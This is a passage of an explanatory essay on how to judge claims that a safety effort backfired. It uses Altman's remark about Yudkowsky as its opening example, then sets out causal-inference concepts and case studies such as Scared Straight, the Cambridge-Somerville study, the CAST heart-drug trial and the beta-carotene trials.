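# Evidence standards for claims that an AI safety intervention backfired

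## What it means to say that a safety effort backfired

A safety effort backfires when it makes the outcome it was meant to improve worse than it would have been without the effort. Researchers in criminal justice and medicine have run experiments to test for this for decades. The claim is newer in AI, and few of the people who make it have tested it. Critics hold that warnings about AI helped start the race to build it, that research on making AI systems safe gave companies the products they now sell, and that some safety bills did more to organise their opponents than to regulate AI.

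One version comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Altman was referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who according to TIME (2023) has spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI systems could, and probably will, kill everyone. In the same post, reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped the London laboratory DeepMind find money when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

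Taken literally, Altman's remark is a ranking of people by how much they sped up AGI. Checking it would require estimating how much later AGI would come without Yudkowsky, then doing the same for every other candidate, including Altman. Altman made no such estimates. He named ways in which Yudkowsky had influence, but even if that influence was real, its effect could be small, because somebody else might have made the introduction or started the company a few months later. He also didn't mean the remark as an accusation, since he suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize, as DT Next reported in a profile. The remark becomes a claim of backfire only for someone who shares Yudkowsky's premise that faster progress towards AGI makes catastrophe more likely. Before turning to the historical record to judge how much Yudkowsky contributed to OpenAI's founding, it helps to know what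 evidence would be needed.

### Failure, harmful step, net harm, foreseeable harm

A person who quotes the post against Yudkowsky may have any of four claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

The mildest is that his warnings failed. He wanted people to slow down or stop, and they went on. An effort that fails leaves the outcome where it would have been anyway, so it wastes time and money but has not backfired. The sight of laboratories racing ahead after two decades of warnings fits failure exactly as well as it fits backfire. (It also fits a modest success, if the laboratories would otherwise have raced faster.)

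A harmful step is a part of an effort that did some damage, whatever good the effort did elsewhere. Yudkowsky played a role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. If the founders would otherwise have gone without that money for years, and if the money brought AGI closer, then the introduction was a harmful step by his own standards, even if everything else he did was helpful.

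Net harm is a much larger claim, that the effort did more damage than good compared with a world without it. TIME lists Yudkowsky among the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want, so anyone claiming net harm has to estimate the benefit of his work as well as the damage. The meeting with the funder may have both brought AGI closer and made it less dangerous, since one can argue that laboratories whose founders had at least heard the warnings are better leaders of the field than trading firms or advertising companies would have been.

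Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on what people knew, or could have known, when they acted. The evidence is what they and their critics wrote beforehand. Foreseeability matters for assigning blame and for deciding what to try next, but it has no bearing on the size of the effect. Nor does a confident prediction of harm show that the harm occurred.

### The half of the subtraction that nobody sees

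The effect of an effort is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. The outcome without it is the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, drew on earlier work by the statistician Donald Rubin and wrote the effect as

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Here u is the unit under study (a person, a school, a country), t is the treatment, c is the alternative, and Y is the outcome some time later. Each unit gets either t or c, so we can observe only one of its two possible outcomes. If a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic course, her teachers will never see the test score she would have got after a year on the old one. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

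Even causal claims that seem obvious depend on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure that the switch did it. Holland pointed out that this confidence assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been going on and off all evening for no apparent reason, the same observation would be much weaker evidence that the switch turned it on.

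He also held that a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause. "Without Yudkowsky's warnings" could describe a world in which nobody raised the subject until 2023, or one in which another writer made the same case to the same readers two years later. Altman's remark might be true in comparison with the first world but false in comparison with the second. Anyone who says that a warning backfired is making one of these comparisons, usually without specifying which.

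There are ways round the problem. A scientist may assume that the unit would have gone on behaving as it did before, which works well for laboratory equipment and badly for teenagers. Or she may give up on the single unit and estimate an average over many:

T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

The average effect is the average outcome under the treatment minus the average outcome under the alternative. We can estimate the first average from one group of pupils and the second from a different group. Holland acknowledged that both approaches depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Random assignment makes the assumption behind the average much more plausible, because a coin toss is unrelated to a child's arithmetic ability.

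### How a fall of 20 points can be a harm of 10

Suppose 60% of the boys entering a programme for young offenders committed an offence in the year before it, and 40% did in the year after. The organisers report a fall of 20 percentage points. But in a comparable group of boys whom the court left alone, the rate fell from 60% to 30% over the same period. The best estimate is therefore that 30% of the boys in the programme would have offended without it. By that estimate, the programme backfired, raising the rate by 10 points, although nobody inside it could have known this without the comparison group.

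The other boys' offending rate could fall even though nobody did anything to them, because of how they were chosen. Suppose that each of 1,000 boys in a town has a 30% chance of offending in any year, whatever he did the year before. This year 300 of them offend. The court picks 300 boys for its attention, and because it works from recent records, it picks mostly boys who have just been in trouble. Of those it picks, 180 offended this year and 120 did not, a rate of 60%. Next year about 90 of the 300 offend, which is half the earlier rate, although each boy's chance of offending is still 30%.

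This is regression to the mean. It appears, as Morton and Torgerson (2003), in *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care*, explain, whenever somebody picks a group for its extreme values on one measurement and then takes a second measurement that does not track the first perfectly. The weaker the connection between the two, the larger the drift back towards the average. (Ordinary chance matters as well. With 300 boys in each group, a gap of 10 points would seldom arise by luck. With 30 in each, the gap is 12 offenders against 9, and luck would produce it often.)

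Something close to the invented case happened in Illinois in the 1970s. Unified Delinquency Intervention Services, or UDIS, offered alternatives to custody for serious young offenders in Chicago's Cook County. Its evaluators counted 60.5 police contacts a month per 100 youths in the three months before the intervention and 17.7 in the three months after release, a fall of 71%. They also reported a drastic fall for youths sent to custody, and the finding reached the *New York Times* and a Senate subcommittee.

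McCleary, Gordon and colleagues (1978), in *A Reanalysis of UDIS*, bought the data and found no evidence that either UDIS or custody had caused the fall. Judges had selected youths whose recent records were at their worst. The youths had also grown older during an average of nine months in programmes or institutions. And 103 of them, over a fifth of the sample and on average its most active offenders, were in the "before" figures but not in the "after" figures. Two earlier experiments should have raised suspicion, because offending had dropped by about as much in their control groups as among the treated youths, roughly 80%. The reanalysis removed the main argument that UDIS had a benefit, but none of this shows that UDIS hurt anyone. McCleary and colleagues even found lower reoffending among youths in UDIS and in custody than in a group from before UDIS existed, though they thought the difference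 could be interpreted in several ways.

*Artifact in Pretest-Posttest Designs* (Maltz, Gordon and colleagues, 1980) concludes that evaluators should not treat a before-and-after fall as a measure of effectiveness. In the studies it examined, a fall of 60 to 70% appeared whatever the type of programme. The artefact is also present in experiments, because judges choose the youths before they are divided into groups, but it affects both groups, so subtracting one group's change from the other's largely removes it.

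Regression to the mean can also make an intervention seem to have backfired. Morton and Torgerson describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees landed worse after being praised for a good landing, and who concluded that praise made pilots complacent. The pattern was real, but their explanation, though plausible, was wrong. A very good landing is partly luck, so the next one will usually be closer to the pilot's average whatever the instructor says.

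### Confounders, anecdotes and late choices

A comparison group helps only if it is comparable. Suppose the court in the invented example sent boys with violent older brothers to the programme and left the rest alone. The 10 points might then reflect the brothers' influence rather than the programme's effect. A factor that differs between the groups and independently affects the outcome is called a confounder. Researchers can match groups on recorded factors, but Clarke, Conti and colleagues (2019) warn in *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* that they cannot match on unrecorded ones. Random assignment balances both kinds in large enough samples.

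An obvious candidate for a confounder is the belief that AGI is possible and perhaps near, which leads some people to warn about AGI and others (sometimes the same people) to build it. Warnings and AI companies would therefore appear in the same years and the same social circles even if no warning caused anyone to found a company. Trends can also mislead. In a field where investment rises in most years, a rise will follow almost any open letter, bill or conference, so a before-and-after comparison would make each of them appear to have caused it.

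People tend to retell the stories of safety efforts that ended in disaster and forget the many more that ended uneventfully. If one effort in fifty backfires, someone who searches a thousand efforts can find twenty examples, and those twenty can make backfire look inevitable. *Cures That Harm* (McCord, 2003) describes five types of crime prevention programme that harmed some participants despite being well designed and well executed. These cases show that care and good intentions do not rule out harm, but they do not give a rate, because McCord chose the programmes for the harm they did. To learn how often a kind of effort backfires, researchers have to list the efforts before knowing their outcomes, then count how many backfired.

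An evaluator who can choose the outcome and end date after seeing the results has the same freedom within a single case. Clarke and colleagues mention a small study of high-risk patients whom a health service managed proactively. Their care at first cost more than the comparison group's, but after six months it consistently cost less. An evaluator could therefore have reported a backfire by stopping in the early weeks or a saving by stopping later. An evaluator of Yudkowsky's warnings has even more choice, and could measure the speed of progress, the money going to laboratories, the number of safety researchers or the state of public opinion, and stop in 2015, 2020 or 2026. That makes twelve combinations, and it would be surprising if none of them looked bad. The remedy is to name the outcome and the period before looking at the results.

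### What is harder about AI

Criminologists can wait and count arrests, but the outcome that matters most to people who work on AI safety is whether a catastrophe happens. The absence of one so far is consistent with their efforts having helped, hurt or done nothing. Researchers therefore use surrogate outcomes, which are easy to measure and stand in for the result that matters, such as investment, the pace of new models or a model's behaviour on a test. A surrogate can get worse while the real outcome improves, or the reverse. For example, if an effort brought AGI forward by two years but also made its builders much better at controlling it, measuring only the pace of development would capture the harm and miss the benefit.

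The other difficulty is that many of the disputed efforts happened only once. OpenAI was founded once, so there is no group of foundings from which to estimate T, Holland's average causal effect. Investigators of single events instead use process tracing, which means checking for the evidence that should exist if each rival explanation were true. Some AI safety measures do allow comparisons. An experimenter can train a hundred copies of a model with a measure and a hundred without it. But this experiment measures only how the models behave on tests, and any conclusion about catastrophe must still be inferred from that behaviour.

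### Four grades of evidence

Evidence of such different kinds needs a common scale. Four grades are enough, provided that each has a minimum.

| Grade | The least it requires |
|---|---|
| Shown | A controlled comparison (cases with and without the effort that are otherwise alike) found the effect on the outcome that the claim names, by more than chance explains. For an event that happened once, records trace every link from the effort to the result and leave no serious case that the result would have come anyway. |
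| Supported | Evidence that could have gone against the claim came out in its favour, but a serious rival explanation survives, or the measured outcome is only a surrogate for the one that the claim names. |
| Plausible but untested | There is a believable mechanism and nothing refutes it. The support consists of anecdotes, before-and-after changes or the word of people with a stake. |
| Contradicted | A test able to detect the effect found none, or found the reverse; or a trace that the claim must leave is missing. |

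The labels are a convention, but there are reasons for their order. Clarke and colleagues, writing for health services, report that evaluators often call random assignment the gold standard. They present matched or adjusted comparisons as the alternative when random assignment is impractical, and they accept simple before-and-after studies for suggesting hypotheses but warn of their built-in bias. A finding of no difference is not always enough to justify the bottom grade. A trial with 30 boys in each group could easily miss a harm of 10 points, so finding no difference would not contradict a claim of harm that size.

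Each case needs two grades, one for the harmful step and one for net harm, and the two will often differ. If a court had assigned boys to the invented programme at random, a reoffending rate 10 points higher would be a harmful step at the grade "shown". If the same boys also finished school more often, net harm would depend on how to weigh a finished education against an extra offence, which no trial can settle. The gap between the two grades is usually wider for efforts that happened only once, because documents can establish that a meeting took place and that money followed, but seldom what the next ten years would have looked like without the meeting.

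Claims of benefit carry the same burden of proof. The evaluators of UDIS claimed a success, as did the public health officials in another of Morton and Torgerson's examples, a meningitis vaccination programme. The programme began when cases were unusually high, so Morton and Torgerson regard the headline fall of 75 to 90% as an overestimate. The same burden applies to an AI company that credits its own safety tests with the absence of disaster, and to a campaigner who credits a law. Refuting a charge of backfire does not establish a benefit, since the effort may have had no effect. Altman's suggestion about the Nobel Peace Prize is a claim of net benefit, and it depends on the same comparison with an unobserved world without Yudkowsky as the charge that he made things worse.

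## Prison visits and counselling for boys at risk

Scared Straight became famous because of a success rate measured without a comparison group. In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting groups of teenagers who were in trouble or seemed to be heading for it. The inmates shouted at them and described prison life, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The visits were meant to deter the teenagers from crime by showing them where it leads. A documentary about the visits, *Scared Straight!*, won an Academy Award and aired on television in 1979. It claimed that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. According to *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013), more than 30 jurisdictions copied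 the programme. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives also held hearings on it.

The criminologist James Finckenauer tested the Rahway programme by randomly assigning 82 young people either to visit the prison or to a control group that did not. He then checked court records for six months. Of those who visited, 41% committed new offences, compared with 11% of the control group.

Judging by the control group, the film's 94% success rate may have been close to what the same teenagers would have achieved without the visit. If 11% of untreated youths offend in six months, and their offences are spread evenly, between 5% and 6% offend in the first three. In a group of 17 that is about one person, which is what the film reported. The comparison is rough, since some of Finckenauer's subjects had no record of delinquency.

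But Finckenauer's experiment was seriously flawed, because only eight of the eleven agencies that referred young people to it followed the random assignment correctly. He ran further analyses to compensate and still found harm, but a gap of 30 points from a small trial with broken randomisation needs support from other evidence.

### Seven trials and an odds ratio

Petrosino and colleagues looked for every trial of prison visits that used random or nearly random assignment and an untreated control group. They found nine, with 946 participants in eight American states. Seven had usable reoffending rates.

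| Trial | Participants | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 |
| Michigan, 1979 | 227 | not given | not given | 1.05 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 |
| Texas, 1981 | 160 | 36–39% | 28% | 1.48 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 |

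"Reoffended" covers different things here, from contact with the police to arrest, and the follow-up periods differ too. The odds ratio puts the results on one scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so if 30 boys in 100 reoffend, the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. If p₁ is the share reoffending in the programme and p₀ the share in the control group,

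odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means more reoffending in the programme group. Pooling the seven trials with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between programmes, gave a ratio of 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). A fixed-effect model, which assumes a single true effect, gave nearly the same result (Petrosino and colleagues print 1.68 in one place and 1.64 in another).

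An odds ratio of 1.72 means 72% higher odds of reoffending, which is close to 72% more reoffenders only when reoffending is rare. Suppose 30 in every 100 boys would reoffend without the visit, which is about the average for the six control groups in the table. Multiplying their odds of 0.43 by 1.72 gives 0.74, which converts to a probability of 42 in 100 (0.74 divided by 1.74). The visit therefore adds about 12 reoffenders per hundred, with a confidence interval of 3 to 23. The same odds ratio adds about 7 per hundred in a group with a reoffending rate as low as that of the New Jersey controls.

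Only two of the seven trials found a statistically significant difference, but all seven found differences in the same direction. If the visits had no effect, each trial would be about equally likely to go either way, and all seven would agree about one time in 64. Removing Finckenauer's trial lowers the pooled ratio to 1.47, which is still just significant, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.11.

Some results favoured the programmes. In Virginia the programme group did better at nine and twelve months, although by then the evaluators had lost about half their sample. In Texas the programme group did better by the boys' own reports of their offences but worse by court records. Petrosino and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been biased, because two of them had published a preliminary finding of harm before the full review. But five of the nine trials came from unpublished reports, so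 any preference among journals for alarming results can't explain much of the review's finding.

This evidence shows that the visits increased recorded offending on average, so the harmful step is graded "shown". Net harm is graded "supported" because nobody has weighed the extra crimes and their victims against the possible benefits. Some literature suggests that the inmates benefit from running the sessions, and in Mississippi fewer participants dropped out of school, though the evaluators could not explain why.

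### Five years with a counsellor

Prison visits last a few hours and are meant to be unpleasant, whereas the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave boys friendly guidance over a long period. Its founder, Richard Clarke Cabot, was a Harvard physician who thought reformatories useless and wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble. NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) recounts that he was convinced this guidance would work but wanted a proper test of it.

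Staff psychologists rated 650 boys from working-class districts of two Massachusetts cities on 142 characteristics and matched them in pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The study later dropped some pairs because of wartime shortages, leaving 253 pairs (506 boys). The boys were between 5 and 13 when the programme started in 1939. Counsellors visited their assigned boys twice a month for an average of five and a half years, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families.

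The first two follow-ups found almost no difference between the treated boys and the controls. By 1956, 107 of the treated boys and 95 of the controls had been convicted of a serious crime, but the treated group had slightly fewer convictions in total (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*). An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the programme had failed but not backfired.

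Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s. NZ Skeptics report that about two thirds of those who had received counselling said it had helped them, and that most remembered their counsellors fondly. But in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, McCord (1978) found that the treated men had done worse than the controls on measures of crime, health, early death, occupational status and job satisfaction. The men may well have been sincere, but they had no reason to know how their matched controls had fared.

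### How many bad results would chance produce?

McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some that look bad. At the usual threshold, a comparison comes out statistically significant 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing, and half of those false positives point to harm. In a follow-up with 57 comparisons, chance alone would produce an average of 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 significant differences, about 1.4 of them for the worse. If the follow-up found the treated men significantly worse on seven outcomes, that would be roughly five times as many as expected. If the 57 outcomes were independent, chance would produce seven or more harmful results in fewer than one in a thousand such studies.

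But the 57 comparisons wouldn't be independent. A man who drinks heavily is also more likely to fall ill, lose his job, get arrested and die young. If the coin tosses happened to put a few more future alcoholics in the treatment group, that chance imbalance would affect several comparisons. So seven bad results out of 57 would be suspicious, but much less conclusive than the calculation suggests.

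One remedy is to combine the outcomes so that each man counts once, however many things went wrong for him. McCord did this in a later analysis, reprinted as McCord (2009), and found that 42% of the treated men and 32% of the controls had at least one undesirable outcome. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 44. This is better evidence than any count of bad results, although she already knew the earlier findings when she did the analysis.

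The finding on crime is also open to doubt because it covers only men with at least one conviction, among whom the treated were more likely to have a second. The coin toss made the two full groups comparable, but not necessarily the offenders within them. The full groups may also have started out slightly unequal. A later reanalysis, cited in the 2022 profile by Welsh and colleagues, found small differences in favour of the controls on 19 of 20 characteristics measured at the start. Because these explanations haven't been ruled out, the claim of harm in middle age stays at "supported".

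### The follow-up into old age

By the next follow-up, 446 of the 506 men had died. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) compared 235 complete pairs in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* and found no significant difference in how long the men lived or what they died of. Eighteen treated men and 14 controls had died before age 40. The median age at death was 69 in the treatment group and 70 in the control group.

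McCord had reported more deaths before 35. Every surviving participant was at least 45 by 1979, so later deaths could not change the number who had died before 35. The two findings differ partly because the researchers used different age cutoffs, and a finding of harm that depends on choosing 35 rather than 40 is fragile. Brandon Welsh, who now directs the study, told Northeastern University's news service that the early deaths "might have been a singular event".

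The later result doesn't show that the programme was harmless. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which men in the two groups died over the whole follow-up, was 1.18, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41. That is compatible with anything from a slightly lower death rate among the treated men to one 41% higher. This follow-up also didn't measure crime, drinking or mental illness, and in 2022 Welsh and colleagues were still working on the men's lifetime criminal records. The evidence that the programme shortened lives is now considerably weaker, but the evidence for the other harms in middle age is largely unchanged since McCord reported them.

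### The harm came before the explanation

McCord first tested several explanations and found some support for the idea that the programme had raised expectations that the boys' later lives did not meet. In 1992, fourteen years after she reported the harm, she proposed a different explanation. Counsellors had sent some of the boys to summer camps (about a quarter, according to her original account), and much of the harm seemed to be concentrated among those boys. She developed the idea with the psychologist Thomas Dishion and a colleague in 1999. Their explanation, now usually called peer contagion, is that troubled boys encourage one another's bad behaviour when adults bring them together, and that long unsupervised stretches make this easier.

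Counsellors, rather than the coin toss, decided who went to camp, and they may have picked the boys they were most worried about, who would have turned out worse anyway. McCord and her co-authors recognised this problem. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still counts the findings as support for peer contagion as a cause. "Supported" seems right for the mechanism too, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the harm itself, because the comparison between campers and other boys was not randomised.

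No one has established how Scared Straight would cause harm. The evaluators of a similar programme in Oklahoma objected that if a two-hour visit is too short to turn a teenager away from crime, it is odd to believe that it can turn him towards it. That is a reasonable ground for doubting a first report of harm, but a much weaker one for doubting seven trials whose results all lean towards harm, because a randomised trial can measure an effect that no one can explain. One of the largest harms came from the Michigan trial of 1967, in which boys toured a reformatory and no inmate gave a presentation. This counts against the popular theory that the inmates' brutality provoked defiance. Peer contagion might be part of the explanation, since delinquents often made these visits in groups of 15 or 20, but none of the trials tested it.

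Because the mechanism is unknown, nobody can say which part of the programme to remove. A prison that replaces the shouting with a polite talk may or may not have removed the part that caused the harm.

### Why the prison visits continued

In 1967, eight years before the Rahway programme began, a short internal document from Michigan's corrections department reported evidence of harm but gave it little emphasis. In Illinois, participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported the visits, even though the young people who went had more contact with the police than those who didn't. In California, the visits improved participants' attitudes on all eight scales used, but more of them were arrested, so attitudes were a misleading surrogate outcome. After these results came out, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme.

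A programme with results like these can still receive good testimonials, because most participants stay out of trouble. If a prison visit raises reoffending from 30 boys in 100 to 42, any of the other 58 can sincerely credit the visit. None of the 42 can tell whether he is one of the 12 extra offenders, since 30 would have reoffended anyway. Teenagers also tend to enter such programmes when their behaviour is worse than usual, so staff and parents are likely to see some improvement from regression to the mean alone.

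The visits also appealed to people who wanted to get tough on crime, gave prisoners something useful to do and cost little, at less than a dollar per participant in one Maryland programme. Prison staff who wrote to Petrosino and colleagues argued that the research did not apply to their own version. That argument is hard to refute when nobody has tested the programme. The reviewers thought the burden of proof now lay with the people running the visits.

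In 2003 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of committing crimes. In 2011 the producer of the original film, Arnold Shapiro, launched a television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, which became the highest-rated show in its channel's history. Shapiro dismissed the trials as out of date, since none was more recent than 1992 and the programme had changed. Petrosino and colleagues found no sign of improvement between the earliest and latest trials they pooled, but those trials ended in 1983, so they can't show whether the newer version is safer. A new trial could, but Petrosino and colleagues doubted that government agencies would pay for one, because so many researchers and officials already believed the programme was useless or harmful.

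## Heart drugs, vitamin pills and safety devices

In the 1980s, doctors had a detailed account of how certain heart drugs would save lives, but patients who took them died more often. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to prevent sudden deaths. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, US regulators approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a related rhythm disorder, although safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease.

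The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, randomised only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so a failure to suppress them could not explain the results. After an average of ten months, as Journal Watch (1991) reported, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, a relative risk (the treated group's risk divided by the control group's) of 2.4, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent, with 43 deaths from arrhythmia in the treated group and 16 in the placebo group.

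A doctor watching individual patients would have struggled to notice the harm. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other nonfatal problems. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

### What a surrogate leaves out

The extra beats were a surrogate outcome. Doctors could count them on a portable monitor within days, whereas counting deaths took hundreds of patients and many months. One way to see how the surrogate misled them is to split the drug's effect in two:

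change in deaths = change through the extra beats + change by every other route

Counting beats gives information about only the first term, and even that information is uncertain. Patients with many extra beats could die more often because the beats kill them. Or a badly damaged heart might cause both the beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would achieve nothing. The monitor doesn't show the second term at all. The trial measured the sum of the two terms, which is what matters to a patient, but it couldn't show how much each term contributed.

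Philosophers of medicine often cite this trial to argue that statistical evidence should outrank reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses a dissent by Holman, another philosopher of medicine, who stresses the financial influence of drug companies. Their dispute is about why doctors trusted the drugs and doesn't affect the death counts.

The harmful step and the net harm are both graded "shown", because the trial counted deaths directly and no benefit of the drugs comes close to outweighing them. But these grades apply only to patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to people with many other heart conditions, who had not been in the trial.

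### Vitamin pills for smokers

The evidence for beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, went well beyond a mechanism. *The Benefits and Risks of Certain Dietary Carotenoids* counts nine major studies that compared the diets of people with and without lung cancer. All nine found less lung cancer among people who ate more carotenoids, the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene. Seven more studies found less lung cancer among people with more beta-carotene in their blood, after adjusting for smoking and other confounders.

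Two large randomised trials then tested the pills on people at high risk. The Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene trial (ATBC) recruited male smokers in Finland, and the Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) recruited smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers in the United States. *Carotenoids and Markers of Oxidative Stress in Human Observational Studies* reports that in both trials the people given beta-carotene had more lung cancer and more deaths from all causes. A third trial, the Physicians' Health Study, gave beta-carotene to American doctors, few of whom smoked. The European Food Safety Authority summarises that trial's result in *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for preformed vitamin A*.

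| Trial | Participants | Dose of beta-carotene | Relative risk of lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBC | 29,133 | 20 mg a day for about 6 years | 1.16 |
| CARET | 18,314 | 30 mg a day for about 4 years, with vitamin A | 1.28 |
| Physicians' Health Study | 22,071 | 50 mg every other day for about 13 years | 0.9 |

The doctors' result doesn't contradict the harm found in Finland. Only 11% of the doctors were current smokers, and only 178 developed lung cancer, so the confidence interval is wide (0.7 to 1.2) and includes the Finnish result. A pooled analysis of four trials, listed in *The Effects of Dietary Supplements on Asthma and Lung Cancer Risk*, found no increase in lung cancer among former smokers who took beta-carotene. Among current smokers it found 24% higher odds (interval 10% to 39%), so the harm is "shown" for that group.

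The increase is also too small to notice without a trial. If 30 in every 1,000 smokers would otherwise develop lung cancer over six years, a relative risk of 1.16 raises the number to about 35.

Many observational studies could agree and still mislead because they may all have shared a confounder. Smokers tend to eat fewer fruits and vegetables, and adjusting for tobacco use removes that problem only if people report their smoking accurately. In the original data, most of the studies of beta-carotene in the blood found a stronger link with fruit and vegetables than with carotenoids, a hint that something else in the vegetables, or in the lives of people who eat them, may have been protective.

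Another possibility is that the studies were right about food but were a poor guide to pills. *Serum phytanic and pristanic acid levels and prostate cancer risk*, a later study of the Finnish men, reports that the pills raised the beta-carotene in their blood 17-fold. *Phytochemicals in Cancer Treatment and Cancer Prevention* suggests that doses far above those in a normal diet may promote oxidation in lungs already damaged by smoke. On either explanation, blood beta-carotene was a bad surrogate, because a large increase that was supposed to be healthy was accompanied by more cancer.

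### A billion dollars of anti-drug advertising

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign put advertisements on television, radio and elsewhere across the United States to discourage 9- to 18-year-olds from using drugs, mainly marijuana. Congress appropriated over $1.2 billion for it between 1998 and 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by GAO, the congressional audit office. Because the campaign was national, investigators had no unexposed group for comparison, whereas in a drug trial they can give half the participants a dummy pill. Public warnings about AI have the same problem.

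The evaluators instead compared young people who remembered many advertisements with those who remembered few. They interviewed a national sample up to four times between 1999 and 2004, starting with 8,117 people and ending with 5,126. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports that most analyses found no effect. But those who remembered more advertisements at one interview were less likely at the next to say they would avoid marijuana, and they believed less strongly that other people disapproved of it. In one comparison from *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009), 82.3% of those who remembered seeing fewer than four advertisements per month later said they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who remembered twelve or more.

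Hornik and Jacobsohn call this a boomerang effect. They suggest that repeated warnings about marijuana may have led teenagers to think their peers were using it. The survey gives that explanation some support, because non-users who saw more of the advertisements were more likely to believe that other young people used marijuana regularly.

Nobody assigned teenagers to see more or fewer advertisements. Those who remember many of them may watch more television, spend more time unsupervised or already be curious about drugs, and any of these could lead to marijuana use even if the campaign had no effect. The evaluators therefore calculated a propensity score, which is the probability that a person with given characteristics would have a given level of exposure. They then compared people with similar scores but different exposure, balancing the groups on family background, media habits, schooling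 and many other characteristics. GAO considered the method sound, but the groups may still have differed in ways the interviewers didn't record.

The measurements were also less reliable than a count of deaths. The evaluators relied on respondents' memory to measure exposure, and 11% claimed to have seen advertisements that had never aired (45% recognised the real ones). The advertising was already running nationally when the interviews began, so there was no measurement from before the campaign. The evaluators also ran many analyses, with two measures of exposure, several attitudes, several rounds and nine subgroups, so some of the significant results could be flukes, as in the Cambridge-Somerville follow-up. But the delayed effects on young people mostly pointed to harm, which would not be expected of flukes.

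The evidence that the campaign changed teenagers' behaviour is weaker than the evidence that it changed their attitudes. Exposure at the third round predicted that more non-users would try marijuana by the fourth, but the confidence interval reached zero, and over the whole campaign there was no significant effect in either direction. *Influence of a Nationwide Social Marketing Campaign on Adolescent Drug Use* (Scheier, 2010) used the same survey to model how each person's recall and drug use changed over time, and its findings differed from earlier accounts of the campaign's effectiveness. When equally serious methods disagree about the same dataset, the study design is probably too weak to settle the question. The claim that the campaign weakened anti-drug attitudes is "supported", but the claim that it led more teenagers to use marijuana is at most "plausible but untested".

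The White House drug policy office, which ran the campaign, told GAO that the evaluation was ill suited to measuring the campaign's impact. The office had once said that national surveys of drug use could not show whether the campaign caused a change. But a GAO official told Youth Today that when the evaluation went badly, the office began citing falling drug use in those surveys to Congress as evidence of success. In one of the main surveys, drug use had begun to fall before the full campaign started.

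### Peltzman's argument about safer cars

In the cases so far, the intervention itself seems to have caused the harm. Risk compensation is a different mechanism, in which the protection works but people respond by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument for it in 1975. In the 1960s the US government had required car makers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without them.

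Peltzman reasoned that drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so they drive faster when a crash is less likely to kill them. He compared actual deaths with a statistical projection of deaths without the rules and concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. By the definitions used here, this result counts as a failure overall and a harmful step for people outside the cars.

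### When does careless driving cancel a seat belt?

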